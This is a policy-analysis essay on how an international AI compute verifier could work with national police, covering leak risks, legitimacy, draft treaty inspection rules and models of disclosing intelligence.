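# Joint enforcement between international AI verifiers and national police: coordination, legitimacy and information leakage

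## What a joint operation would involve

In joint enforcement of rules on AI computing power, an international body (the verifier) and the police divide the work. The verifier checks whether states and companies keep to an agreement on how much computing power they may gather or what they may do with it. It has no police powers, so when it suspects a violation, only the national authorities (the police, customs, prosecutors and licensing agencies of the state where the suspected site or person is) can enter by force, seize hardware and put someone on trial. No AI verifier exists as of December 2026, but there are draft agreements for one, and weapons inspectors, sanctions monitors and export officials have long had to work with national governments on similar terms.

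### Why chips, and what counts as a case

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sets out the case for checking compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. The most capable models need a great deal of it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware sits in large buildings that outsiders can find, and inspectors can measure what a stock of chips can do. Suppliers can also withhold chips, which is not possible with an algorithm once copies are in circulation. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, so a register could start at very few factories.

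A site may mix several generations of chip, so verifiers can count its hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would give the same computing power. Electricity use offers a rough cross-check. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 5,000 of them running at full power draw about 3.5 megawatts before cooling. That load would stand out in a supposedly empty warehouse but not in a factory. The argument that sites can be detected is strong for the largest ones and weakens as they get smaller.

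A compute-related case could begin with several kinds of breach. If smugglers move chips across a border in violation of export rules, the evidence is in invoices, customs declarations and serial numbers. If an owner bought chips lawfully but never declared the cluster (a group of chips wired together to work on one job), the presence of the hardware at the site is most of the proof. A forbidden training run on registered chips is the hardest case, because the offence is in what the chips computed. Proving it requires logs, code and perhaps the model, which are what a company guards most closely.

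Renting computing capacity complicates all of this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a developer can rent it in another jurisdiction, so the chips never move and the suspect never enters the country where they are. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* describes new American restrictions on Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models.

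Some checks could be done without human visitors. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes techniques in which the inspected party runs code on its own private data. Both sides have read the code, and the verifier sees only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have already demonstrated a version. Harack thinks the existing technology, confidential computing, is probably good enough for commercial models, but is not confident it would hold if the United States or China tried hard to break it. The method is also of limited use for enforcement because it needs an operator who agrees to run the code. Someone with 5,000 smuggled chips in a warehouse will not agree, so somebody has to enter the warehouse. International law does not let a foreign body do so by force without the state's consent.

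### From the first lead to the report

Suppose a warehouse near a port draws four megawatts day and night and appears on no declaration.

The first lead might be a thermal image from a satellite, a gap between a chip maker's sales and the declared stocks, a call from an employee, or a file from a member state's intelligence service. The head of the verifier's analysis unit decides whether to open a case. The supplier of the information may have attached originator control, a rule that lets the supplier decide who else may see it, so the verifier may hold information it is not allowed to share. At this stage, leaks could come from the supplier or from the verifier's own staff, who are all citizens of some country and may feel loyal to it.

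Analysts then assess the lead, mostly by looking for innocent explanations. The warehouse might be a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine. The analysts decide whether to ask the electricity company for meter readings, ask the chip maker for serial numbers, or simply ask the government about the building. Any of these would help, but with each enquiry another outsider learns that someone is interested in the building.

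If the suspicion still stands, the verifier's director decides whether to make a referral, which means passing the suspicion and some or all of the supporting information to national authorities. A governing board might have to approve, in which case its members would see the information too. Deciding how much to send is difficult. An address and a one-line allegation reveal almost nothing, but may give the police too little to show a judge. The thermal images and the employee's statement would probably satisfy a judge, but would also put the verifier's method and source in a police file. Once the referral is sent, the ministry that receives it, the investigating unit, or anyone either of them consults could leak the information.

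A prosecutor decides whether to apply for a search warrant and a judge decides whether to grant it. The application has to give reasons, so it includes some of the verifier's information, which clerks handle and the defence may later read. If the seller's bank records are abroad, the prosecutor also has to ask a second state for help, and officials there learn about the case from the request. Some kinds of help depend on dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both states, and an undeclared cluster could easily be an offence in one state but not in the other.

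A police commander decides when to enter. Technical staff from the verifier might come along, since few police forces know what to photograph in a server hall. Cutting the power wipes the chips' working memory and can lock encrypted disks, so an officer who does this as a routine part of securing the building may destroy evidence of what the chips were doing. Police and inspectors may also see customers' data, network layouts, or an unrelated company's model. Under rules known as managed access, inspectors can answer their question without seeing such unrelated secrets, for instance by following an agreed route and taking only permitted measurements. Anyone in the search party could still leak what the rules failed to cover.

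The hardware then goes into storage or to a laboratory. The prosecutor decides who may examine it and must be able to show that nobody altered it. Even if the verifier and the prosecutor are both honest, their interests conflict at this stage. The verifier wants the serial numbers immediately because they may lead to another warehouse, while the prosecutor would rather release nothing before trial. Technicians and contractors may also have access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, which fit on a portable drive.

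At trial, the prosecutor chooses the charges and the judge rules on what the defence may see. Prosecutors have a duty to disclose relevant evidence to the defence, including evidence that helps the accused. If the case rests on a thermal image, a competent defence lawyer will ask how the verifier made it and how often such images mislead. A prosecutor who cannot answer without breaking a promise to the verifier may have to drop the charge. Anything revealed in open court is available to everyone, including other owners of undeclared clusters.

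Finally, the verifier's director decides what to report to the member states. They will want to know whether the violation has ended and whether the host government dealt with it honestly, and the suspicious ones will not accept a bare assurance. But every member government reads the report, and officials in any of them could leak it to the press or to a company with something to hide.

An agreement could change this order by sending in the verifier's own inspectors first. They would carry out a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site where they suspect an undeclared or forbidden activity. The police would be brought in only if the inspectors found something or the owner refused them entry. The police would then have much firmer grounds for a warrant, but the owner would have had hours or days of warning.

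### What can leak, and what each leak costs

A tip-off warns a particular target before a search, seizure or arrest. It can quickly ruin a case, but the danger lasts only until the police are inside.

Method exposure shows targets how the verifier detects violations, which helps later violators avoid detection. If the warehouse owner's trial reveals that he was caught because of heat, the next owner will spend money on hiding it. Similarly, Harack notes that a developer who knows the detailed content of tests on AI models can "teach to the test" and pass while defying the tests' purpose. Some test content is also dangerous in itself, such as questions that probe a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

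Exposing a source reveals which employee called or which intelligence service supplied the file. The employee may lose their job or suffer worse harm. The service may stop sharing intelligence, and because services don't announce such decisions, the verifier might take a long time to notice.

The loss of commercial or state secrets is different because it can harm someone who did nothing wrong. Harack writes that companies fear competitors will learn the insights behind their products, and states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. His main argument for replacing human observation with code where possible is that inspectors remember what they see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal other things of strategic value. So a government that is complying can still have a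 decent reason to refuse inspectors.

Protecting against one leak often makes another worse. A referral that gives the police few details protects the verifiers' methods, but the police may then have to make their own enquiries, which the target can find out about. A fast raid leaves little time for someone to tip off the target, but also little time to agree on what the search party may look at.

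### Four tests of legitimacy

An operation that leaks no secrets can still fail if courts or states refuse to accept it. Legal authority means that some law or treaty permits each step and each person's part in it. A valid police warrant does not automatically cover a foreign expert who enters with the officers. State consent means that the government on whose territory the operation takes place has agreed to it, either in advance by joining a treaty or case by case. Advance consent is more useful to a verifier, because a government that decides case by case can refuse when the operation matters most.

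A verifier is impartial if it would have acted the same way against another state's companies. This will be hard to show when most leads come from one side of a rivalry. When Washington tightened its limits on rented chips in November 2026, Beijing called the move "economic coercion", WPXI reported. A verifier that acted mainly on American files about Chinese firms would face the same accusation, even if the files were accurate.

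The test of fair treatment is whether the accused can see and contest the evidence. This conflicts directly with the wish to keep methods secret. Meeting the other tests does not resolve the conflict, since a government's consent to a search does not help the defendant.

### Who is hiding from whom

So far we have assumed that the police want to find the warehouse, which is fair when a private party is hiding from its own government. The smuggler has probably also broken the host state's customs law, and the police have company registers, informants and wiretaps that the verifier lacks. It therefore makes sense for the verifier to refer the case to them early and in full.

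Now suppose that the warehouse belongs to the defence ministry, or to a company that the government has decided to protect. Referring the case to the police then means, in effect, referring it to the suspect. The police become the most likely source of a tip-off, and the more detailed the file, the more the violator can learn from it about detection. The warrant never comes, or it comes a week late, when the racks are empty. There will be no trial. The verifiers have to report to member states near the start of the operation instead of at the end, because pressure from other governments is the main sanction left, and they have to rely on a challenge inspection instead of a police search. Authorities in other countries can still help, for example where the middleman who sold the chips keeps his accounts.

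Many cases would fall between these two. A provincial governor may shield a data centre that the national government would like to close. A state may also obstruct an investigation through its general laws, even if it had no part in the violation. According to WPXI, a US advisory warned companies in China that they could be penalised for complying with US sanctions and export controls; China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory a smear and said that foreign firms that obey Chinese law have no reason to worry. If the American reading of Chinese law is right, a supplier in China could be breaking the law by giving shipping records to foreign investigators.

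The verifier has to choose whom to tell before it knows whether the government is already aware of the site. The site's size gives some indication, since a government could easily be unaware of a four-megawatt load in a port district but could hardly be unaware of several hundred megawatts. It also helps to know whether the same authorities have acted on earlier referrals. The verifier could also test the police by sending a referral with little detail and monitoring the site's power use. If the load collapses the next morning, the police may have leaked the referral, but the verifier will have lost the case by finding out.

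### Where things stand

The two states with the most at stake have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, which falls far short of agreeing to inspections. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident-alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the idea days later. Both governments' statements include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither mentions inspections (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The dialogue runs under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so economic officials are in charge of it, not police or prosecutors.

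The agenda for the November US-China AI talks covered definitions, warnings and testing. Bessent expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 listed what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what should happen if a side fails to report. The last item is the closest either list comes to enforcement, but it still concerns information that governments volunteer about themselves.

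The incident channel was not working when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Several people with knowledge of the talks had told Reuters this shortly before the meeting, without explaining the delay, according to To Thema Online's *Συνάντηση Τραμπ*. Contact still depended largely on senior officials speaking to each other directly. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not settled who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert.

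The summit produced announcements but little written text. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of these announcements included the opening of the incident channel. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that another round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but that date comes from one outlet, and whether the round took place is unconfirmed.

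An inspection agreement does not look close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and VOA reported that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Within the United States, the nearest thing to outside checking is an accord between the White House and leading AI companies. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those auditors will work for the companies, and their job does not include searching for undeclared warehouses that belong to others.

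## What draft AI agreements say about inspectors and police

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out, clause by clause, an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, by which they mean AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to such work, and they acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The draft includes deadlines, quantities and voting rules, and it gives police and inspectors separate tasks, so readers can check whether the rules fit together. They cannot tell from a draft whether officials would follow the rules. For example, a minister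 might press a police chief to take a week over a task that the agreement requires within 24 hours.

The central rule limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs, that can be used in training. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, a limit some developers had already passed by 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed this limit by accident. That many chips would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

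An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body serves as the verifier, but its role is limited. It collects declarations, sets standards and coordinates, while member states do much of the inspecting with their own staff and intelligence services.

### Police find the chips, inspectors check the police

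Each state would have 120 days to find the chip clusters on its territory, list them and bring them into declared facilities. Its police and regulators have the strongest tools for this, because they can make owners report their chips, demand complete sales records from manufacturers and distributors, question the technicians who build data centres, and open a criminal investigation if they suspect concealment. Owners of large data centres could leave their chips in place and accept monitoring, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs. Scher and colleagues suggest eminent domain for this in the United States, which is the power to take private property for public use with compensation.

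Inspectors would get samples of the sales records instead of the full set, and a few interviews as spot checks. They would have satellite images and electricity data, and could accompany the police during searches and transfers. Their job is to confirm that the police did not overlook a cluster and, more importantly, that the government did not hide one.

Only the police would run sting operations, in which officers pose as buyers or sellers of chips or infiltrate a smuggling ring. Scher and colleagues rate stings as very useful for finding clusters of roughly 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and give them no role for bigger ones. That seems right, since a purchase of 10,000 chips shows up in the manufacturer's records, while someone who wants 30 can go to a broker. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China, and the width of that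 range suggests that little is known about the trade.

The proposal rules out cross-border stings because they would violate sovereignty. But smuggling crosses borders, so officers may catch the local broker and never reach the supplier. The police "may" share what they learn with the international inspectors but have no duty to. A commander would often have good reasons not to share, such as protecting an undercover officer who is still in place. A government could also publicise the arrests that make it look diligent and conceal the rest, and inspectors could not easily tell the difference. Stings are probably useless against a state's own secret project, as the proposal acknowledges, because the police would be investigating their employer.

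The treaty text gives states 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but according to an appendix, the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents is expected to take up to two years. If that forecast is right, nearly every honest government would be in breach from the fifth month. An inspector who then found 40 undeclared chips could not tell whether the host government was cheating or had not yet finished its search.

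A bigger gap is that the draft has no procedure for the verifier to refer a suspicion to the police, although a government that discovers a forbidden training run must halt it and report it to the verifier. The draft also leaves open what inspectors who accompany officers may do if the owner objects, and whether their findings could serve as evidence at a trial. Each state must have an agency that can punish forbidden research and must pass whatever laws this needs, so national law is probably meant to fill the gap. But the United States and China are the only countries with which the verifier must share everything, so the police in a third country might never hear about a suspicious warehouse in their port district.

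Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could not simply sign a treaty that China leads, so it would have to consent to inspections in another way. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI inspectors could enter Taiwanese sites on a similar basis. But the draft would give China a vote on each challenge inspection there, which Taiwan's government might find harder to accept than the presence of inspectors.

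### Who can stop an inspection

Under Article X of the draft, any member state can request a challenge inspection. If the council considers the information and approves the request by consensus, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours. The inspected and requesting states must both accept the inspectors, so the verifier keeps lists of approved people to save time. No state has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

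A suspected council member can block an inspection because the draft does not require members to abstain when the site is on their own territory. If an American satellite detects a suspicious warehouse on the Chinese coast, China can veto a visit, and the United States could do the same for a warehouse in Texas. A larger council would only add vetoes, some of which members would use to shield allies. But if the United States and China agree to inspect a site in a third state, that state must admit inspectors even though it had no vote. The inspection would have legal authority because the state consented when it joined, but few people would call the system impartial.

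Sending inspectors into China or the United States requires both countries' votes. Only the council can formally find a violation, and it also needs consensus to do so, which means a guilty council member would have to vote against itself. Article XII offers a way round this by letting any member state with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" without a vote. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes, which could mean bombing a data centre in either country. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, must follow milder steps such as sanctions. The council reviews them afterwards, but a council member that had acted could veto the criticism.

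Scher and colleagues put this threat in writing because they think clarity will deter violations, and perhaps it would. Their precedents include the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. But the threat also makes refusing an inspection much more dangerous, even if the government refuses only because the building houses code-breakers.

There is still a case for consensus. The great powers will join only if the agreement suits their security interests, and neither is likely to let a rival enter any building the rival names. Each would also have a reason to approve requests fairly often, because it will want the other's approval later. A refusal also gives other states information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that states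 could presume it hides a worse one. The MIRI draft would need an explicit clause to do this, because it gives members the right to vote no.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all members of the treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours. They must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Because the threshold is a share of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed. The requesting state and the inspected state can't vote, so on a council of 40 that included both, 30 of the other 38 members would have to vote against the inspection to stop it.

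The chemical rule cannot be applied unchanged to a council of two. If one member accuses the other, neither can vote, so every inspection goes ahead, subject only to the annual limit of 20. Neither power seems likely to accept that. A council of a dozen or more could use the rule, but the United States and China would have to give up the control that the draft was written to secure for them.

A good voting rule does not guarantee that states will use it. In April 2018 the United States led a missile strike on sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why Washington, if it had such specific intelligence about the facilities, did not request a challenge inspection before launching missiles. The treaty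 text was sound, but the state with the best information chose not to rely on it.

### What an owner can do in 24 hours

Access within 24 hours is quick by the standards of arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country's point of entry, and the team must then travel to the site. Whether 24 hours is quick enough depends on the size of the cluster and what the owner needs to hide. The table uses figures from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their theoretical speed. The number of servers and the last column are calculated from those figures.

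| H100-equivalents | Eight-chip H100 servers | Target for registering the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Share of that done in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,500 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours | more than eight full runs |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | Day 1 | 28 hours | 86% |
| 1,000 | 125 | Day 10 | 12 days | 9% |
| 100 | 13 | Day 100 | 117 days | under 1% |
| 16 | 2 | Year 2 | 2 years | 0.1% |

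The owner of a cluster just above the limit could remove its two servers in a van in a morning. A prepared crew with lorries could perhaps empty a hall of 125 servers overnight. Removing 1,250 in a day looks very hard, but there seems to be no published test of how fast this could be done. A large site would also still have its substation and cooling plant, so inspectors would recognise it as an emptied data centre.

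The draft provides for a cordon to prevent removal. While the host prepares to grant access, other states may watch the site, and officials "from a Party" may search people and vehicles as they leave. The text does not specify which party. If the host's own police do the searching, the cordon is worthless when the host is complicit. Foreign officials would first have to get there, and would then be stopping lorries on public roads in another country. The 24 hours start when the council calls for the inspection, but a council member under suspicion will have known about the request since the debate began.

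An owner with 10,000 chips who was well into a forbidden training run could finish it within the 24 hours, send the trained model out over a fibre line and delete the logs. Inspectors would then find only idle chips. This is a good argument for the draft's rule that possessing an undeclared cluster is itself a violation, since the chips would still be evidence of possession after the logs were gone.

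The host government may also need some of the 24 hours to comply with its own law. It has promised access to a building that a private company owns, and if the company refuses entry, the police may have to ask a judge for a search warrant.

The limit of 20 inspections a year, roughly one every 18 days, protects states from harassment, but a cheating government could plan around it. To protect one hidden site, it could put up warehouses full of electric heaters and let inspectors use up their quota on them. Under the same proposal, inspectors would also visit all aluminium smelters, which draw enough power to disguise a large data centre, and would start looking at such sites within the first ten days. In a country with more than 20 smelters, these visits alone would exceed the annual limit unless the agreement counted them as routine.

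### Who gets to see the file

Article X contains two contradictory promises about information. The verifier must protect state secrets, business secrets and the identity of whistleblowers, whose names it may reveal only when strictly necessary. It must also give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering or withholding anything. If an engineer at a hidden Chinese cluster reported it through the verifier's confidential channel, the verifier would be both forbidden and required to give Beijing the engineer's name. Even without the name, Beijing would learn from the report which site was under suspicion, and the engineer would have little anonymity if the site had only 40 engineers.

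The whistleblower clauses are otherwise generous. They cover contractors, officials, suppliers and relatives as well as employees. They cancel secrecy agreements that would prevent a report, treat retaliation as a violation of the treaty, and have member states offer asylum and safe-conduct papers to whistleblowers and their families. But asylum only helps people who get out before their government learns what they did. The draft also allows American and Chinese officials to interview AI researchers, but the researcher's home state may supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, and few researchers would reveal a secret government project in front of an official from their own government.

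Scher and colleagues suggest that the verifier could borrow originator control from intelligence services. If the United States supplied a thermal image of a Chinese warehouse, the verifier would then need American permission to show it to China. But the duty to share everything would require the verifier to show China the image anyway. American officials would expect this, so they would withhold the image or degrade it to hide how good the satellite was, and a degraded image might not persuade anyone. Other states have even more reason to hold back. If Japan's intelligence service sent the verifier a file about a Chinese site, the file would go to China, and Japan would have no seat on the council to influence what happened next.

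The text could be made coherent by applying originator control only to states other than the two leaders, the United States and China. Those two would then see everything, and other states would see only what the supplier allowed, although this would make the two classes of member more obvious. A better solution would be for the verifier to withhold information about a suspected site from its host state until inspectors are inside. But a suspected council member would still see the file when the council met to vote, so the delay works only if that member also has to leave the room.

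The Chemical Weapons Convention only partly avoids this problem. The inspected state receives the inspection request before the team arrives, and the request must include the information behind the suspicion. But the accusing state writes the request and can choose its words. It would lose that control if everything it had sent to the verifier were automatically passed to the inspected state.

The duty to share may matter less in practice than it appears to. Both powers would run their own verification alongside the common one and would probably keep their most sensitive material to themselves, leaving the common verifier with declarations and harmless leads. When the two powers disagreed about a site, each would rely on evidence the other could not check, and the verifier would have little of its own to add.

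### What other designs settle

For their plan to locate and monitor chips, Scher and colleagues cite Baker's report and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Scher co-authored the second, with Harack as lead author.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, describe six layers of verification, each of which could give some assurance if the others failed. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three that depend on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The scheme covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so it would not apply to a smuggler with two servers.

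The authors think a state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, whereas the human layers need little preparation. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely on informants and spies. These are the sources governments most want to protect. Baker and colleagues also note that outsiders find intelligence hard to check, so the police might get very little that they could show a judge.

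They advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used as punishment, for instance by requiring several parties to approve its use. The MIRI draft includes such a tool, since it lets the verifier call for chips that the council can switch off remotely. The council could then shut down a cluster without a warrant, police or entry to the building, but it couldn't switch off older smuggled chips that lack the feature. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown also raises the same problem as the vote on inspections, because the suspect could be one of them.

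In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses whether each of 24 tools the IAEA uses to check nuclear programmes could work for AI. She rates compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility because they need a central body with the power to demand them. The MIRI draft depends on such an inventory, which states would update every 90 days. She gives her highest rating to a database of public material such as news reports, patent filings and shipping information, modelled on one that the IAEA refreshes twice a day. Independent researchers could build it without any government's consent. Its coverage would be patchy, but it could supply a first lead, which a prosecutor could present in open court because it has no secret source.

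Other authors leave the powers of an international body for later. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) draws lessons from the chemical and nuclear agreements, such as the value of offering members help with peaceful uses, and lists the body's core powers and decisions as a subject for future work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., Safe AI Forum, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that outsiders can check, and distinguishes approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues expect that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, and more contact with public authorities and industry.

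Negotiators may decide to leave out whatever is hardest to inspect. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that in 1963 the nuclear powers failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests and signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. A similar AI agreement would cover declared data centres but not undeclared warehouses. It would be much easier to sign, and the police would have no part in it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* already lists access and verification among the concerns that could trouble the US-China talks.

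### What past treaties chose

Earlier treaties give some idea of which of these designs governments have been willing to sign. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) draws on an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. It sorts the inspectors into three types: states that inspect each other, a new organisation created by the treaty, and an existing organisation. The paper came out of a two-day event in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students worked with the data.

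Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and international organisations supplied the inspectors in 4.9 per cent. Under multilateral treaties, international organisations supplied them in 47.4 per cent of cases. International organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The database has ten clauses that forbid interference with "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites and other national surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment from them. All 17 are in bilateral treaties.

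The paper concludes that history strongly favours an international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. Its figures support that conclusion less firmly, since more than half of the multilateral cases had no such inspectorate. Drafters also tend to copy clauses from related treaties, so the 99 mechanisms reflect fewer than 99 independent choices. The percentages cover only what diplomats wrote down, not how often inspectors gained entry or whether the local police helped them.

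The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is meant for the whole world to join, but oddly, it takes most of its mechanisms from treaties between two rivals. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present at a facility and approve any training run between the two thresholds, and each power would conduct its own verification. The clause that protects satellites and other surveillance comes from a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and would be new in a multilateral agreement, according to the Uppsala data. This may be the only arrangement that Washington and Beijing would accept, but the other members would be living under rules designed largely for those two powers.

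Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect recruitment to be difficult. Chemical and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The international chemical inspectorate already loses expertise because it caps employment at seven years. Under an AI agreement, the industry would want to hire most of the people qualified to inspect a data centre. A state whose approval was required for each inspector could plausibly object that a candidate had worked for a competitor or soon would.

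Their most interesting proposal is to let an anomaly in the monitoring data, such as an unexplained electrical load, trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. They observe that states have not invoked formal challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron. An automatic trigger would also avoid the vote in the MIRI draft, but someone would still have to set the threshold. If the threshold is public, the owner of a hidden cluster will stay just below it, and if it is secret, the inspected state will suspect that its rivals chose it. Cold stores and cryptocurrency mines would also trigger inspections. Even after an automatic trigger, the host government would still have to send someone to let the inspectors in.

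## Formal models of when to share a secret detection method

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the duty to share everything covers only information the verifier already has. No treaty can make a government hand over a satellite image that nobody else knows it took. The government will weigh how much the case matters against what it would lose if violators learned how it found them, and the verifier and the prosecutor will face the same choice later. Political scientists and game theorists have modeled such choices, though not for AI. Any numbers used for an AI case are illustrative, since there seem to be no published estimates of how long a method for finding hidden chips stays secret. But the models help to work out which way a decision should move when leaks, court rules or stakes change.

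### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal intelligence about another state's violations but hold back because doing so would expose their sources and methods. Their book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), defines the incrimination benefit as what the informed state gains by proving a violation, and the adaptation cost as the harm it suffers when others learn what it knows and change their behaviour. The state faces a dilemma only if both are present. It faces none if the violator is its own ally, because it gains nothing by disclosing the violation, or if its evidence comes from a newspaper, because disclosure does it no harm.

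Disclosure can do damage quickly. According to the book, when Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned what the drones had photographed and could go back to destroy the mass graves. The damage can also last. After the United States published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, a 1963 CIA memo complained that the Soviets would "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The United States did keep its human source hidden at the time. According to War on the Rocks, the public learned only later that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, had also been supplying information.

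Carnegie and Carson make their argument in words, but it can easily be written in symbols. Let B be the incrimination benefit and A the adaptation cost. A state that can only publish or stay silent will publish if B is greater than A. If it can also share the information in confidence with an international body, and the chance of a leak is L, the expected cost of sharing falls to L × A. The state then shares if B is greater than L × A. With illustrative values of 4 for B and 10 for A, the state would not publish, but it would confide in any body with a leak risk below 40 per cent.

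So the body does not have to be leakproof. In a draft of the book's theory chapter by Carnegie and Carson, an official admitted that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. The systems were still useful because most other governments could not get in. This is less reassuring for an AI verifier, because the governments best able to break in may be the ones under suspicion. Under the MIRI draft, L would be 1 for any file about a Chinese or American site, since both governments see everything.

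A state could try to remove the sensitive details before publishing. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, because a court needs the details and other governments won't trust an accuser who withholds them. Tearlines, the portions of an intelligence report that an agency has approved for disclosure, are a partial counterexample. National Intelligence University (2024) describes how American agencies have used them to pass on warnings about terrorism. But a warning only has to persuade someone to take a precaution, and police have to show more than that to get a search warrant.

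Sharing intelligence only with trusted allies doesn't solve the problem either. Carnegie and Carson give the example of an American government that would show raw intelligence to Britain and Australia but needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board. Their solution is a body that receives the details, checks them against other information and publishes only its conclusions. It needs secure storage and a reputation for neutrality. If it also has inspectors, it can send them to the site and publish what they find, so the original intelligence can stay secret. A police search could do the same for an AI verifier, since serial numbers from the racks can replace a satellite image as evidence at trial, though not in the warrant application, which comes before the search.

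### The evidence from nuclear cases

Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on the IAEA. They collected new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency, and analysed what they describe as the full universe of nuclear proliferation cases. Their replication data draw on CIA and IAEA documents, the US National Archives and two collections of declassified papers. In their book's chapter *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) conclude that when the IAEA strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

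The result supports the theory, but the test has to separate the agency's reforms from everything else that changed at the time. Carnegie and Carson compare the periods before and after the reforms, which they say the end of the Cold War made politically possible. The end of the Cold War could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence and given some of them less reason to want a bomb. Of the 14 states the book lists, only Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan have records that begin before the end of the Cold War and run well past it. Eight of the other records end by 1991, and Syria's begins in 2000. A fall in suspected facilities could also mean that states hid them better. On the other hand, archives tend to release old files first, so the data may miss some recent sharing.

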